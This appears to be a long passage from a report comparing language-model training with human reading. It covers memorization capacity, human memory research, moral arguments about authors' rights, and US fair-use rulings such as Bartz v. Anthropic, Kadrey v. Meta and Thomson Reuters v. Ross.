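At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which would leave one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the capacity experiment, whose largest models had only 20 million weights. But it would have to be wrong by a huge factor for the Llama model to store all its training data.

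The model still has plenty of room for individual books. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter once you account for how predictable the language is. At that rate, *The Great Gatsby* takes about 270,000 bits, so 28.8 billion bits could hold more than 100,000 novels of its length if the model stored nothing else. Limited capacity prevents the model from storing everything, but it could store a given author's books.

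### A billion bits for a lifetime

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people hold about a billion bits in long-term memory. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes one of his calculations. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or heard words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would show. He often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to remove what an intelligent person could guess. He then divided the amount remembered by the study time and got about two bits per second for every kind of material.

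Two bits per second for 16 waking hours a day over 70 years comes to about 2.9 billion bits. Landauer's other methods, including one based on how many words students know, also gave answers of around a billion bits. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated only what an adult has learned about English, and arrived at about 12.5 million bits. Of these, 12 million concern the meanings of words and only about 700 concern syntax. They also note that Landauer's estimate drew a detailed critique.

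The estimates for an 8-billion-weight model (28.8 billion bits) and a person (a billion bits) measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that the model remembers 29 times as much. Both leave out what a learner could have guessed. But Morris and colleagues measured a ceiling, by training models on the same strings until the models could hold no more. Landauer measured how much people took in from limited study. His lifetime total assumes that they kept taking it in at the same rate, and makes no allowance for what they forget in later decades. Landauer stressed the difference between memory and capacity in the title of his reply to the critique, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

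Mollica and Piantadosi cite an estimate that the brain has a physical capacity of 10¹³ bits, which is 10,000 times Landauer's figure. The estimate is based on the number of connections between cells in the cortex. Nobody knows how much of that capacity memory uses. The gap is much smaller for an artificial network, because a weight stored in 16 bits held about 3.5 bits.

A total in bits is also a poor guide to how much people remember word for word. By Shannon's estimate, a billion bits would be enough for about 3,700 novels the length of *The Great Gatsby*, but no one can recite that many, so people evidently use their memory mostly for other things.

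### What people keep of a sentence

In 1967 Jacqueline Sachs published an experiment in which people listened to recorded passages and then judged whether a test sentence matched one they had heard. In one original sentence, a man sent a letter to Galileo. For some listeners, the test sentence had the same meaning but a different word order. For others, it said that Galileo sent the letter. When the test came immediately, listeners noticed both kinds of change. After about 80 more syllables, roughly half a minute of speech, they still noticed when the sender had changed but mostly missed changes in wording.

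Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, explains such results by proposing that people form two memories of the same sentence. A verbatim trace records its exact form, and a gist trace records what it meant. People form both when they encounter the sentence, so the gist is not a degraded copy of the wording, but the verbatim trace becomes inaccessible sooner. The theory also explains why people often feel sure they heard a sentence that fits a story but was never in it. The two traces don't correspond neatly to the hippocampus and neocortex, since the hippocampus keeps reduced descriptions of events and the neocortex can store a poem word for word.

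People can remember exact wording for a lifetime if they work at it. Many Muslims memorize the whole Quran, often as children and often without being native Arabic speakers. The text has roughly 77,000 words, about as many as the first Harry Potter novel. Memorizing it usually takes years of daily recitation to a teacher who corrects mistakes, and people must keep reciting it afterwards to retain it.

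Song lyrics take less effort, and most adults can sing many songs they never set out to learn. Repetition helps, and so does the form, because the next word has to fit the tune and often has to rhyme, which rules out most mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that a language model reciting a passage likewise gets some of the words from its general command of language. Both singers and models can therefore recite more of a text than they have stored about that text alone.

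### Copying without knowing it

People can also reproduce something while believing they have invented it, which psychologists call cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism. In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy asked groups of four students to take turns naming examples of categories such as sports, musical instruments and four-legged animals. Each student later tried to write down their own four answers for each category, and then to think of new ones that nobody had given.

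According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), between 3 and 9 percent of answers belonged to somebody else. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) reports that 75 percent of students claimed at least one of another person's answers when recalling their own, and 70 percent repeated an old answer when trying to give new ones. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of answers and the others are shares of students. A student who gives 16 answers, each with an 8 percent chance of being someone else's, has a 74 percent chance of at least one such error.

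Brown and Murphy required students to fill in every blank, so some may have written answers that they suspected were not theirs. Later researchers removed this requirement and still found copying. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had groups of students invent unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe, then write improvements to some of them. A week later, the students tried to recall their own original ideas and could leave blanks. They wrongly claimed an average of 0.26 ideas that they had only heard and about 1.4 that they had improved, although there were equal numbers of each. Working on an idea seems to leave a memory much like the memory of having thought of it.

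According to the review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), the leading explanation for why people mistake someone else's idea for their own is that they remember the idea but lose track of where it came from. People also make the opposite mistake. When Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, asked people to recall a partner's ideas as well as their own, they credited their own ideas to the partner more often than the reverse.

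The best-known case of unintentional copying outside the laboratory is George Harrison's 1970 song "My Sweet Lord". A court found in 1976 that he had subconsciously copied the melody of "He's So Fine", a hit for the Chiffons.

These findings show that people can reuse material without intending to or realizing it. They are sometimes also taken to show that people copy just as models do, but the experiments involved only single words, such as "saxophone", and short ideas, such as a use for a brick. They are not evidence that a reader could unknowingly write out a page of a novel. A reader who copied without realizing it would more likely reproduce the plot or a striking phrase, because people remember those after forgetting the rest of the wording.

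### Amount, conditions and reliability

People do store some text word for word, and models do not store everything they train on. A person who knows the Quran by heart has memorized about as much text as Llama 3.1 70B has memorized from *Harry Potter*. But the model also memorized nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and several other books, along with parts of many more. A few people may know several long texts by heart, but ordinary readers remember almost none of the wording of the novels they read.

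People who memorize a long text usually do so on purpose, reciting it until they get it right. They can learn song lyrics without trying, but a song is only a few hundred words long. A model's training program, by contrast, applies the same rule to every passage, and the developer may not know which passages the model has memorized until someone tests it.

After training, a model's weights stay fixed, so the probability that it will reproduce a passage is the same on the thousandth attempt as on the first, given the same prompt and settings. A person's recall depends on practice, tiredness and how long ago they learned the text. A model can also reproduce a passage for far more people than one person could recite it to, because millions may use the same model. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a model has a one in a thousand chance of reproducing a passage, and a million users enter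 the words that precede it, about 1,000 of them would receive the passage.

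## The moral argument that training is like reading

Anyone who reads a novel may use what she learns from it without asking the novelist. The equivalence argument gives AI developers the same freedom, and it has two premises:

1. People may learn from any work they can lawfully read, without the author's permission.
2. Training a model on a work is like a person's learning from it in every morally relevant respect.

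If both are true, developers may train a model on any work they can lawfully read, without the author's permission.

The second premise allows for morally unimportant differences, such as the fact that a model runs on silicon. A critic therefore needs to identify a real difference between training and reading and give a principle that makes it morally important.

Many people in the industry hold some version of the argument, and *Unfair Learning* (Atkinson, 2025) collects examples. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that AI should be free to read the open internet and learn from it, just as people are. Suno, whose software generates songs, compared its model in court to a human musician. Nvidia answered a lawsuit over YouTube videos by saying that "Anyone is free to learn facts and ideas from publicly available sources." The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that calling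 training theft is as inaccurate as calling human learning theft.

Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, argues that the freedom to learn belongs to people, who should not lose it because they use a machine. This avoids the objection that software has no freedoms. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. On this view, anyone who can lawfully open a web page may also analyse it with software and build on the result. Search engines have long done this, copying pages to build an index without negotiating with every website. Perault accepts that developers may not get around paywalls and that a model's output may not infringe copyright.

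The best version of the argument rests on the usual reasons for letting people learn freely, which don't depend on how brains work. Nobody owns facts, ideas or general styles, the author still has her book after someone learns from it, and new work depends on old work. Lemley and Casey (2020, *Fair Learning*) add that people, like machines, often copy an author's expression when they want only the ideas in it. They also doubt that developers could license all the works they need, so they expect that a right to refuse would mostly prevent training rather than get authors paid.

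### What people may do in order to learn

Atkinson, a legal scholar, uses the comparison with people against AI companies, claiming that every argument for letting them copy works freely applies at least as well to individuals. Companies say that their models turn the material into something new, but people do too, and their work resembles the original even less often because they memorize less. Companies say that more material makes a model more capable, but it also makes a student more capable. They say that models benefit society, but so do the people who develop scientific theories and invent artistic genres. Suno also argued that it could make copies as a necessary step towards songs that infringe nobody's copyright, but people also have to take some of a film into their brains to learn from it.

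In a later essay, *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?*, Atkinson says that if these arguments were enough, no legal argument would stop a film student from downloading every film ever made without paying. At present the law forbids this, and it doesn't excuse her photocopying a textbook just because she is learning from it.

Brauneis (2024) points out in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* that human authors usually pay for the works they learn from, directly when they buy a book and indirectly when a website shows them advertisements. The freedom to learn from a book has therefore never included the freedom to get it by any means. The equivalence argument fails at its first premise for pirated books such as those in Books3, however closely a model resembles a brain.

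Atkinson's comparison has less force for free web pages, since people may learn from those too. He replies that authors put work online in exchange for things like advertising revenue, a reputation or potential customers, and that a company's scraping software gives them none of these. He also notes that hackers and others repost paywalled books and films on open sites. If companies could use whatever they found there, more people would have a reason to repost protected work. Perault's limit to lawful access is meant to exclude some of these copies, but a developer who collects billions of pages can't easily check who had the right to post each one.

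The comparison could also support the opposite conclusion, that people should have the freedom AI companies want. Lemley and Casey think it reveals a problem with copyright law as a whole, which restricts people who copy only to learn. Grimmelmann had earlier observed in *Copyright for Literate Robots* that the law excused copying by computers but still held people liable. Atkinson makes a good case that treating companies better than people is inconsistent. To decide whose treatment should change, he relies on a separate principle, that copyright should promote science and the arts.

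A defender of training can answer that the film student gets the experience the film-maker is selling, whereas a model enjoys nothing, so the film-maker loses no viewer. Some legal scholars call such training a "non-expressive use". Brauneis replies that people also buy works to learn from them, so education is part of what an author sells. Someone who reads a thriller only to study its plotting still has to get a copy lawfully. Atkinson objects that this defence gives a model more freedom than a person because it is less like a person. The defence is compatible with the equivalence argument, since a model might take ideas from a film as a viewer does without enjoying it. But it depends on the film-maker not losing a sale, and any likeness between models and people doesn't strengthen it.

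### Perfect recall, no recall and an erasable memory

Models do retain more wording than readers, but the measurements in the last section show a large difference only for some books.

A woman who could remember every word of a book after one reading would seem to do nothing wrong if she bought a novel, read it and wrote a different one of her own. But if she dictated the first novel to anyone who asked, its author would have a clear complaint. A defender of training would conclude that memory is harmless in itself, so the rules should cover only what a model outputs.

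A critic could say that we excuse Ines's memory because it is part of her mind, and nobody has the right to inspect it, sell it or make her erase it. A company can do all three with its model. Ines can also decide whether to recite. On this view, the weights are more like a shelf of photocopies than a memory, at least for the books the model can recite.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) offers a way to define a guarantee against recitation. It compares a real model with a hypothetical "clean-room" model, trained on data without a particular copyrighted work or anything derived from it. If a developer could prove that nobody is noticeably more likely to get a novel's text out of the real model than out of the clean-room one, a novelist who objected only to recitation would have no complaint left.

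Many critics would object to training even if models never reproduced the works they trained on. Brauneis assumes that a model's outputs are not substantially similar to those works, and still doubts that training should be free. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, discusses image generators that reproduce training pictures and concludes that this happens too rarely to be the main wrong. Word-for-word memorization gives authors a strong objection when a model can recite their work, but it doesn't explain why authors whose work it can't recite should have a say.

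CLS theory suggests another case, in which a model's main weights hold only general patterns and a separate store holds particular passages, as the hippocampus holds episodes. If a novelist objects, the developer deletes her passages from the store. Apple's memory blocks are a step in this direction, although they are not divided by book.

A defender of training would say that this model is much closer to a human reader than current models are, and that it treats authors better than a reader could, since no one can make a reader forget. A critic who cares about consent would reply that deleting a novel later is not the same as asking permission first. The general weights would also keep whatever they had gained from the novel. Atkinson likewise argues that deleting a file after training leaves the developer with the benefit. A more brain-like model could therefore answer the objection about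 recitation, but it would hardly affect objections about consent, competition or money.

### The copies that training uses

A reader needs one copy of a book, which she usually returns or keeps on a shelf, while a developer downloads the text, cleans it, stores it in a dataset and feeds it to the model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that companies sued over training concede that they copied works into their training data, and defend the copying as fair use, an exception in US copyright law. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) distinguishes these copies from any copy inside the model or in its output, and notes that many scholars, and at least one court, accept copying for training as fair use.

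The simplest reason the copies might matter is that copying someone's work without permission is wrong in itself. Craig (2025), in *The AI Copyright Trap*, rejects this idea as one of the mistakes that lead people to expect too much of copyright law. Everyday judgments seem to support Craig. If a student photocopies a chapter from a library book, studies it and recycles it the next day, few people would think the student had seriously wronged the author.

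A developer might also store nothing. The training program would open each page on the author's own website, adjust the weights and discard the content, much as a visitor reads a page and closes it. An illustrator who objects to training would probably still object just as strongly, because her complaint seems to be more about what the company does with her work than about the files it keeps along the way.

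The copies do matter when they come from a pirate site, replace a purchase or are passed on to others. Books3 could supply any number of companies with novels that none of them had bought. But these complaints are about how books are obtained and distributed, and they would apply equally to a person who never trained a model.

### One teacher and a hundred million pupils

Large models train on far more text than a person could read. One Llama model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at the usual three quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 86,000 years to read that much.

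Reading doesn't obviously become wrong when someone does more of it. A scholar who has read 10,000 novels needs no more permission from their authors than one who has read ten. But Brauneis offers a reason scale could matter. Copyright law controls copying and public performance but not private reading, and he argues that this arrangement assumes people with limited memory and attention. If a learner can take in nearly everything ever published, that assumption fails, and the freedom to read without permission may no longer be justified.

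Goetze draws on John Locke's principle that people may claim things from a common stock if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Goetze acknowledges that training doesn't use up a picture, so the principle doesn't apply directly. But paid work for artists is limited. A human artist studies a few works at a time and produces new ones slowly, while an image generator draws on its whole training set and produces pictures very quickly. Goetze argues that the generator violates the spirit of Locke's condition by crowding out human artists.

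A defender of training would say that a language model is like a writing teacher who has lawfully read thousands of novels and now teaches a hundred million pupils by video. Many of her pupils write novels that compete with the ones she read, but neither she nor they seem to owe the older novelists anything.

A critic can point out that the pupils still have to do the writing. Each spends years practising, and most of them probably go on buying novels. Suppose instead that they learn nothing and ask the teacher for a finished novel, which she writes in a minute and gives away. Her output would then seriously threaten the novelists' income, although she has read exactly the same books. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) reports that one judge rejected the comparison between training models and teaching children to write, in a ruling that warned of this kind of harm.

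This harm doesn't depend entirely on whose books the model trained on. If a developer trained a model only on novels whose copyright had expired, and it still took half of a living novelist's readers, she would be just as badly off even though the developer had used none of her work. Losing customers to a competitor doesn't by itself give anyone a right over how that competitor learned. In practice, though, training on her own books may help a model compete with her. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that readers preferred such models' output to work by expert human writers.

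A developer can duplicate a trained model exactly and run many copies at once, while a teacher can't copy herself and each new pupil has to start from the beginning. A teacher's pupils benefit from books they never bought, and we don't usually charge them for it. This weakens the argument that authors lose because a developer needs only one copy of each book, while a hundred million human learners would buy or borrow a great many.

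Running many copies of a model matters more when it multiplies another problem. If one person recites a novel at a dinner party, the author loses very little. If a million copies of that person recited it over the phone day and night, they could replace the bookshop. The same holds for competing work, since one human imitator can take only so many commissions and many copies of a model could take far more.

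These considerations give a society good reason to change its rules. In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose a "learnright", an exclusive right to license works for AI training. They justify it by the speed and low cost at which machines process information, without claiming that machine learning is wrong in itself. Perault objects to requiring permission for lawful learning, because large companies could pay for complicated licences more easily than startups. That disagreement is about which rule would have the best effects. Even if a new rule would be better, a developer might have wronged nobody under the old one.

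### When nobody wants to read the book

People read because they are curious, bored, lonely or studying for an exam. Most people think a language model in training has no such reasons. The philosopher Bozenhard writes that AI systems lack intentions, desires and consciousness, although he cites other philosophers who think AI systems could be blameworthy. No experiment described so far in this report settles whether models have reasons like ours.

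The difference between a reader and a model would matter if people may learn freely because learning is important to the learner. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) summarizes an argument of this kind that James McIntyre developed in 2026. Suppose creators had very broad rights over their works, similar to patents, which let them block uses that copyright allows. A reader's freedom of thought would usually outweigh those rights, but a model has no freedom of thought, so the rights would still apply to it. This account fits a reader with perfect recall well, because we protect her mind even when it holds a whole novel.

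The argument's weakness is that it assumes creators have these broad rights, which McIntyre himself doubts. If an author has no claim over what others learn from her book, a learner needs no special freedom to outweigh it, just as a weather station needs no freedom of thought to record the temperature without permission.

McIntyre therefore prefers to argue that a website may admit human readers and block the software that collects training data, just as an art gallery may let visitors look at its paintings and forbid photography. Bozenhard replies that this protects the owner of the website, who is often not the artist. Few artists can bargain with a large platform, and Meta has used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007 to train its own models.

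Bozenhard proposes that people have "inspirational responsibility" for how they use other people's work. We praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, and we blame plagiarists. We can even ask someone why they are reading a book of misogynistic jokes. A model can't answer such questions or deserve praise or blame. Bozenhard thinks creative life depends on this responsibility, which helps sustain originality and trust among artists, and concludes that it gives a reason to restrict AI training without restricting people.

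One objection is that the developer chose the training data and can answer for it. Bozenhard replies that so many people could then share responsibility that there would be too much of it rather than too little. That might make blame hard to assign, but companies often share responsibility among many employees. He also leaves open what property right authors would gain. He describes something valuable about human learning but doesn't yet explain why an artist should be able to stop a process that lacks it.

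Perault's version of the equivalence argument is less vulnerable to these objections, because the people who build and use models do have interests in learning. This interest is clearest when someone asks a chatbot to summarize an article she could lawfully read herself. The article is then in the model's context window, and she is the one who learns from it. Training is less closely connected to her freedom to read, because a company does it in advance, for a product, with works she may never ask about. She does have an interest in a capable assistant, but it is an interest in the company's product as much as in any particular book.

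### Profit and the theft of labour

Authors rarely receive a share of what their work helps AI companies earn. Bahl and Rose (2026), in *Human remixes pay creatives, AI just pays shareholders*, contrast this with human remixing, which pays the original artists. According to The Skeptic's *Generative AI is only a threat to writers if they’re not paid*, a 2025 position paper estimated that paying for the labour of writing the training data, even at very low rates, would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as everything else the companies do to build and run their models. That figure is the cost of producing the texts again, not what the companies earn from them, so we can't use it to work out a fair share.

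People often profit from other people's work without owing them money. A café beside a theatre earns more on show nights, and a crime writer may owe her career to Agatha Christie. Craig calls it a fallacy to infer that someone must have a property right in something because it has value. Anyone who thinks AI companies owe artists money because they profit from the artists' work needs to explain how training differs from these cases.

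Goetze's account of theft is an attempt to do this. He starts with the protests of artists against image generators and separates several meanings of "theft". Training is not a heist, because the artist still has the picture. Plagiarism means taking credit for someone else's work, and image generators can help people do that, for instance by imitating a living artist's style. But not every use of a generator is plagiarism. He concludes that the artists' main charge is the theft of creative labour, which he supports with an argument from Locke:

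1. People own themselves, and so they own their labour.
2. An artist mixes her labour with ideas, techniques and other materials that belong to nobody, and so she owns the result.
3. Taking the result to build a product without her permission is therefore a kind of theft.

Goetze quotes an artist who compares AI companies to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers. The bread is real and took work to bake, but the farmer never agreed to supply the wheat.

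But if using a picture without permission is theft, then every painter who learned from another painter's work without asking is a thief. Goetze's main answer is that artists share their work under an accepted understanding that other people will study it and take inspiration from it, so a student doesn't need to ask. Until recently, most artists didn't know that companies were collecting their pictures to build image generators, and that understanding didn't cover it. He compares this to a social network using family news to target advertisements when people posted it to keep in touch with friends. A company that goes beyond what people have implicitly agreed to has to ask, and if it doesn't, it treats them only as a means to its own ends.

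He adds two objections based on John Rawls's theory of justice, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the people who are worst off. The first is that image generators take income and opportunities from artists, many of whom earn little, while large technology companies gain. The second is that ignoring artists' wishes on such a scale damages their self-respect, which Rawls counts among the goods that a just society distributes fairly.

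The argument from custom explains why a person may study a picture and a company may not, even if the two learn in the same way. But customs change, and an artist who posts a drawing today probably knows that companies might train on it. Goetze could reply that people can know about a practice without accepting it, as they do with pickpocketing. The artist's objection would then be decisive, but she could equally object to a rival studying her drawings. Goetze would need to explain why the artist's refusal binds the company and not the rival. Perault would add that software was reading web pages for search engines long before image generators existed, so the custom was never limited to human readers.

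The argument from justice explains the difference better, since a single rival can't put a whole profession out of work. But Goetze acknowledges that the inequality would remain even if companies paid artists royalties for training. If so, asking permission wouldn't fix it either, because a few artists could agree and the generators would still displace the rest. Verso's *Labor not property* argues instead that artists should make their claims as workers. It warns that the campaign for stronger copyright would turn parts of culture that nobody has ever owned into property, and proposes making AI systems public utilities, like water or libraries.

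If a charity trained a model on the same pictures and gave it away, nobody would profit from the artists' labour. The artists would still lose commissions, though, and the charity would not have asked them, so Goetze's objections about consent and lost income would remain. Atkinson would be more lenient, since he limits his argument to companies that train general-purpose models for profit and thinks nonprofit research may deserve more freedom. The charity should satisfy someone who objects mainly to profit, but many protesting artists would probably still object.

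| Difference | Evidence | Does it bear on the moral argument? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word memory | Real for some books and models, slight for most books | Yes, for works that a model can recite | Other people can get the author's wording, but a model that couldn't recite would escape the objection |
| Stored copies | Real, and the companies concede it | In part | Pirated or circulating copies harm authors, while a private copy that replaces no sale does little harm |
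| Scale and speed | Real and very large | Yes | The freedom to read arose among people with human limits, which is a reason to reconsider the rules for machines |
| Duplicating the learner | Real | Mainly through other differences | It multiplies recitation and competing work |
| No learner with an interest in reading | Widely accepted, but nobody has measured it | Yes, against a freedom that belongs to the model | Freedom of thought doesn't protect a model, but developers and users have interests, and the author still needs a right for them to infringe |
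| Who profits | Companies rarely pay the authors, though a fair share is hard to estimate | Yes, as a question of fair distribution | It supports sharing the gains, but profiting from someone's work is not always theft |

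## Whether courts treat training like reading

American judges have mostly considered AI training under fair use, an exception that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. The party that claims fair use has to prove it, and judges weigh four factors from the Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first factor, judges ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. A reviewer who quotes three lines of a poem has a far stronger claim to fair use than a shop that sells photocopies of the poem.

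So far judges have ruled on AI training at summary judgment, where a judge can decide without a trial if the undisputed facts are enough to settle the matter. The judge must interpret the evidence in favour of the side that the ruling would go against. A judge may therefore assume that a model memorized a book without finding that it did.

### Readers and schoolchildren

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California ruled on fair use in June 2025. His *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and later bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. To train a model, it copied selected books from this library, removed headers and page numbers, and converted the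 text into tokens, which it copied repeatedly during training. The plaintiffs said that the trained model held another copy in compressed form, and Alsup accepted this for the purposes of his ruling.

The authors argued that training Claude on their books was like using the books to train a person to read and write, and that they should be able to refuse. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. People may have to pay to get hold of a book, he wrote, but making them pay each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable". He wrote that someone who read and memorized all the modern classics and then imitated a blend of their best writing would not violate the Copyright Act, because copyright doesn't extend to methods, concepts or principles.

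Alsup returned to the comparison when he considered the effect on the market. The authors predicted that Claude would cause an explosion of competing works, and he assumed they were right. But he thought they could make the same complaint about "training schoolchildren to write well", and that the Copyright Act doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition.

The authors also objected that computers should not be allowed to do what people do, which is the objection that the comparison between training and reading most needs to answer. Alsup replied that an earlier ruling they had cited was different because it concerned a legal search engine whose makers had used copied text to build a rival product. He cited no evidence that models learn as people do. His reasoning about the purpose of the use didn't need any, because he held that generating new text is a different use of a book from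 reading it, so that part of the ruling would probably stand without the comparison. The comparison matters more to his reasoning about the market, where it was his main reason for disregarding the competing works.

Wolters Kluwer's *How Metaphors Can Make or Break AI Copyright Cases*, a post on the legal publisher's blog, calls this use of the metaphor circular. A judge describes a program as a reader, then points out that charging readers for learning would be absurd. The absurdity depends on the description, so it can't show that the description is right.

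Alsup assumed, in favor of the authors suing Anthropic, that its models had memorized their books almost word for word and could have reproduced them. That is far more memorization than Cooper and colleagues found for most books in the models they tested. The assumption did not change the result, because Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and its users, and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users. If it had, Alsup wrote, they "would have a different case".

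He applied the four factors separately to the copies Anthropic used for training, the print books it had bought and scanned, and the pirated library it kept:

| Factor | Training copies | Bought and scanned books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | For | For | Against |
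| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |

Comparing training to reading doesn't excuse Anthropic's pirated library either. Anthropic's lawyer conceded at the hearing that a research purpose doesn't entitle anyone to take any textbook they want. Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies, but in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, so no appeals court reviewed his ruling on training.

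### "Not how a human reads a book"

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors over the training of the Llama models. He called the comparison with schoolchildren an "inapt analogy". He reasoned that a model threatens the market for the books it was trained on in a way that children who learn to write from books don't, because one person can use it to produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

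Chhabria also said that a training program combines a passage with other text "billions or trillions of times", which "is not how a human reads a book". The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, quotes this in *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* as support for its view that the two kinds of learning have little in common. But Chhabria's objection to Alsup concerns what people can do with the finished model, so it would be just as strong if the program read each book once, from the first page to the last.

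Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagree about market dilution, the loss an author suffers when many cheap new works draw readers away without copying hers. Suppose a romance novelist's sales fall from 10,000 copies per book to 6,000 after generated romances fill the online shops, and no generated book contains a sentence of hers. Under Alsup's reasoning, the lost 4,000 sales don't count against fair use, while under Chhabria's they can count heavily if the novelist can prove that the model caused them.

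The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did not prove that Llama's output would dilute the market for their books, and they had hardly tried to. They argued mainly that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected the claim about fees because he thought authors had no right to that market. He rejected the claim about snippets because Llama never produced more than about 50 words from any of the books in tests. Meta won, although Chhabria stressed that his ruling did not make its training lawful in general. Some summaries, including the Wolters Kluwer post, present the two decisions as opposites. Their reasoning conflicts, but both developers won on training.

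The finding about snippets fits later measurements by Cooper and colleagues, who recovered almost nothing of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B but most of the first Harry Potter novel. If J.K. Rowling had been the plaintiff, the record before Chhabria would have been very different.

### The Copyright Office on human memory

In its May 2025 report on AI training, published a few weeks before these rulings, the U.S. Copyright Office rejected the comparison with human learning. The Office advises Congress, and courts don't have to follow its report. The Copyright Alliance quotes both of the Office's reasons.

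One reason is that people have no general right to copy in order to learn. A student can't claim fair use for copying every book in the library and has to buy the books or borrow lawful copies. The Office saw no reason to allow more copying "simply because it is done by a computer". This point holds even if brains and networks learn identically.

The other reason is about memory. People keep "only imperfect impressions" of what they have read, filtered through their personalities and histories, while training involves "the creation of perfect copies" that a machine can analyse almost instantly. This reason is harder to defend because it compares a person's memory with the developer's training dataset, which is where the perfect copies are. After training, a model retains only what is in its weights, and researchers can recover very little of the wording of most books from them. It would be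 fairer to compare a reader's memory with the weights, or a reader's shelf of books with the dataset.

Compared that way, the Office is right about some books, such as *1984*, and overstates the difference for most.

### A search engine trained on headnotes

The earlier case that Alsup distinguished has since led to the first US appeals court decision on AI training and fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judge's opinion, and attach them to the relevant passages. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions asked in plain language with passages from judges' opinions.

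Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross trained its program. Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. The writers labelled the passages great, good, topical or irrelevant, and the program learned from the labels which passages answer which questions. The writers used Westlaw headnotes for many of the questions. In an invented example, if a headnote stated that a landlord who keeps a deposit without giving reasons must repay it, the memo would ask whether a landlord who gives no reasons must repay the deposit, and its "great" passage would often be the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

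Ross presented this as learning. Its lawyer argued that the company had taught a machine to think like a lawyer, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* (2026). He also told the judges that the ruling against Ross "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the Third Circuit's transcript of the June 2026 hearing.

The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes had the creative spark copyright requires, and that Ross's use of them was not fair because it served a highly similar purpose and Ross meant to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had run advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms had switched.

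The court needed no theory of machine learning to decide the case. The same two questions would have arisen if Ross had hired a hundred clerks to answer customers' questions from a card index of copied headnotes. The holding also does not depend on Ross's program having memorized anything, since its users received passages from judges' opinions, which are in the public domain, and never the headnotes.

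Anthropic's users also received no protected text, yet Alsup ruled for the developer. The rulings differed because Ross used legal research material to make a legal research service, whereas Alsup considered a model that writes new text a different kind of product from the books it was trained on.

The Third Circuit noted that Ross's program was not generative AI, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court went out of its way to say so. Lawyers still expect the ruling to be tested in generative AI cases. Madigan (2026) makes the case for copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The trial court had made the same distinction in 2025. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, asked then what exactly sets generative AI apart, and found little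 guidance in the trial court's opinion.

If Ross lost because it competed directly, being generative may protect some AI products better than others. A chatbot that writes a sonnet does something very different from a legal database, but one that answers "what happened in Parliament today?" may do much the same job as a newspaper.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. An editor who states a point of law accurately in the judge's own terms may have few choices of wording. If this criticism is right, Thomson Reuters should have lost before the court considered fair use.

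### Human learners can infringe too

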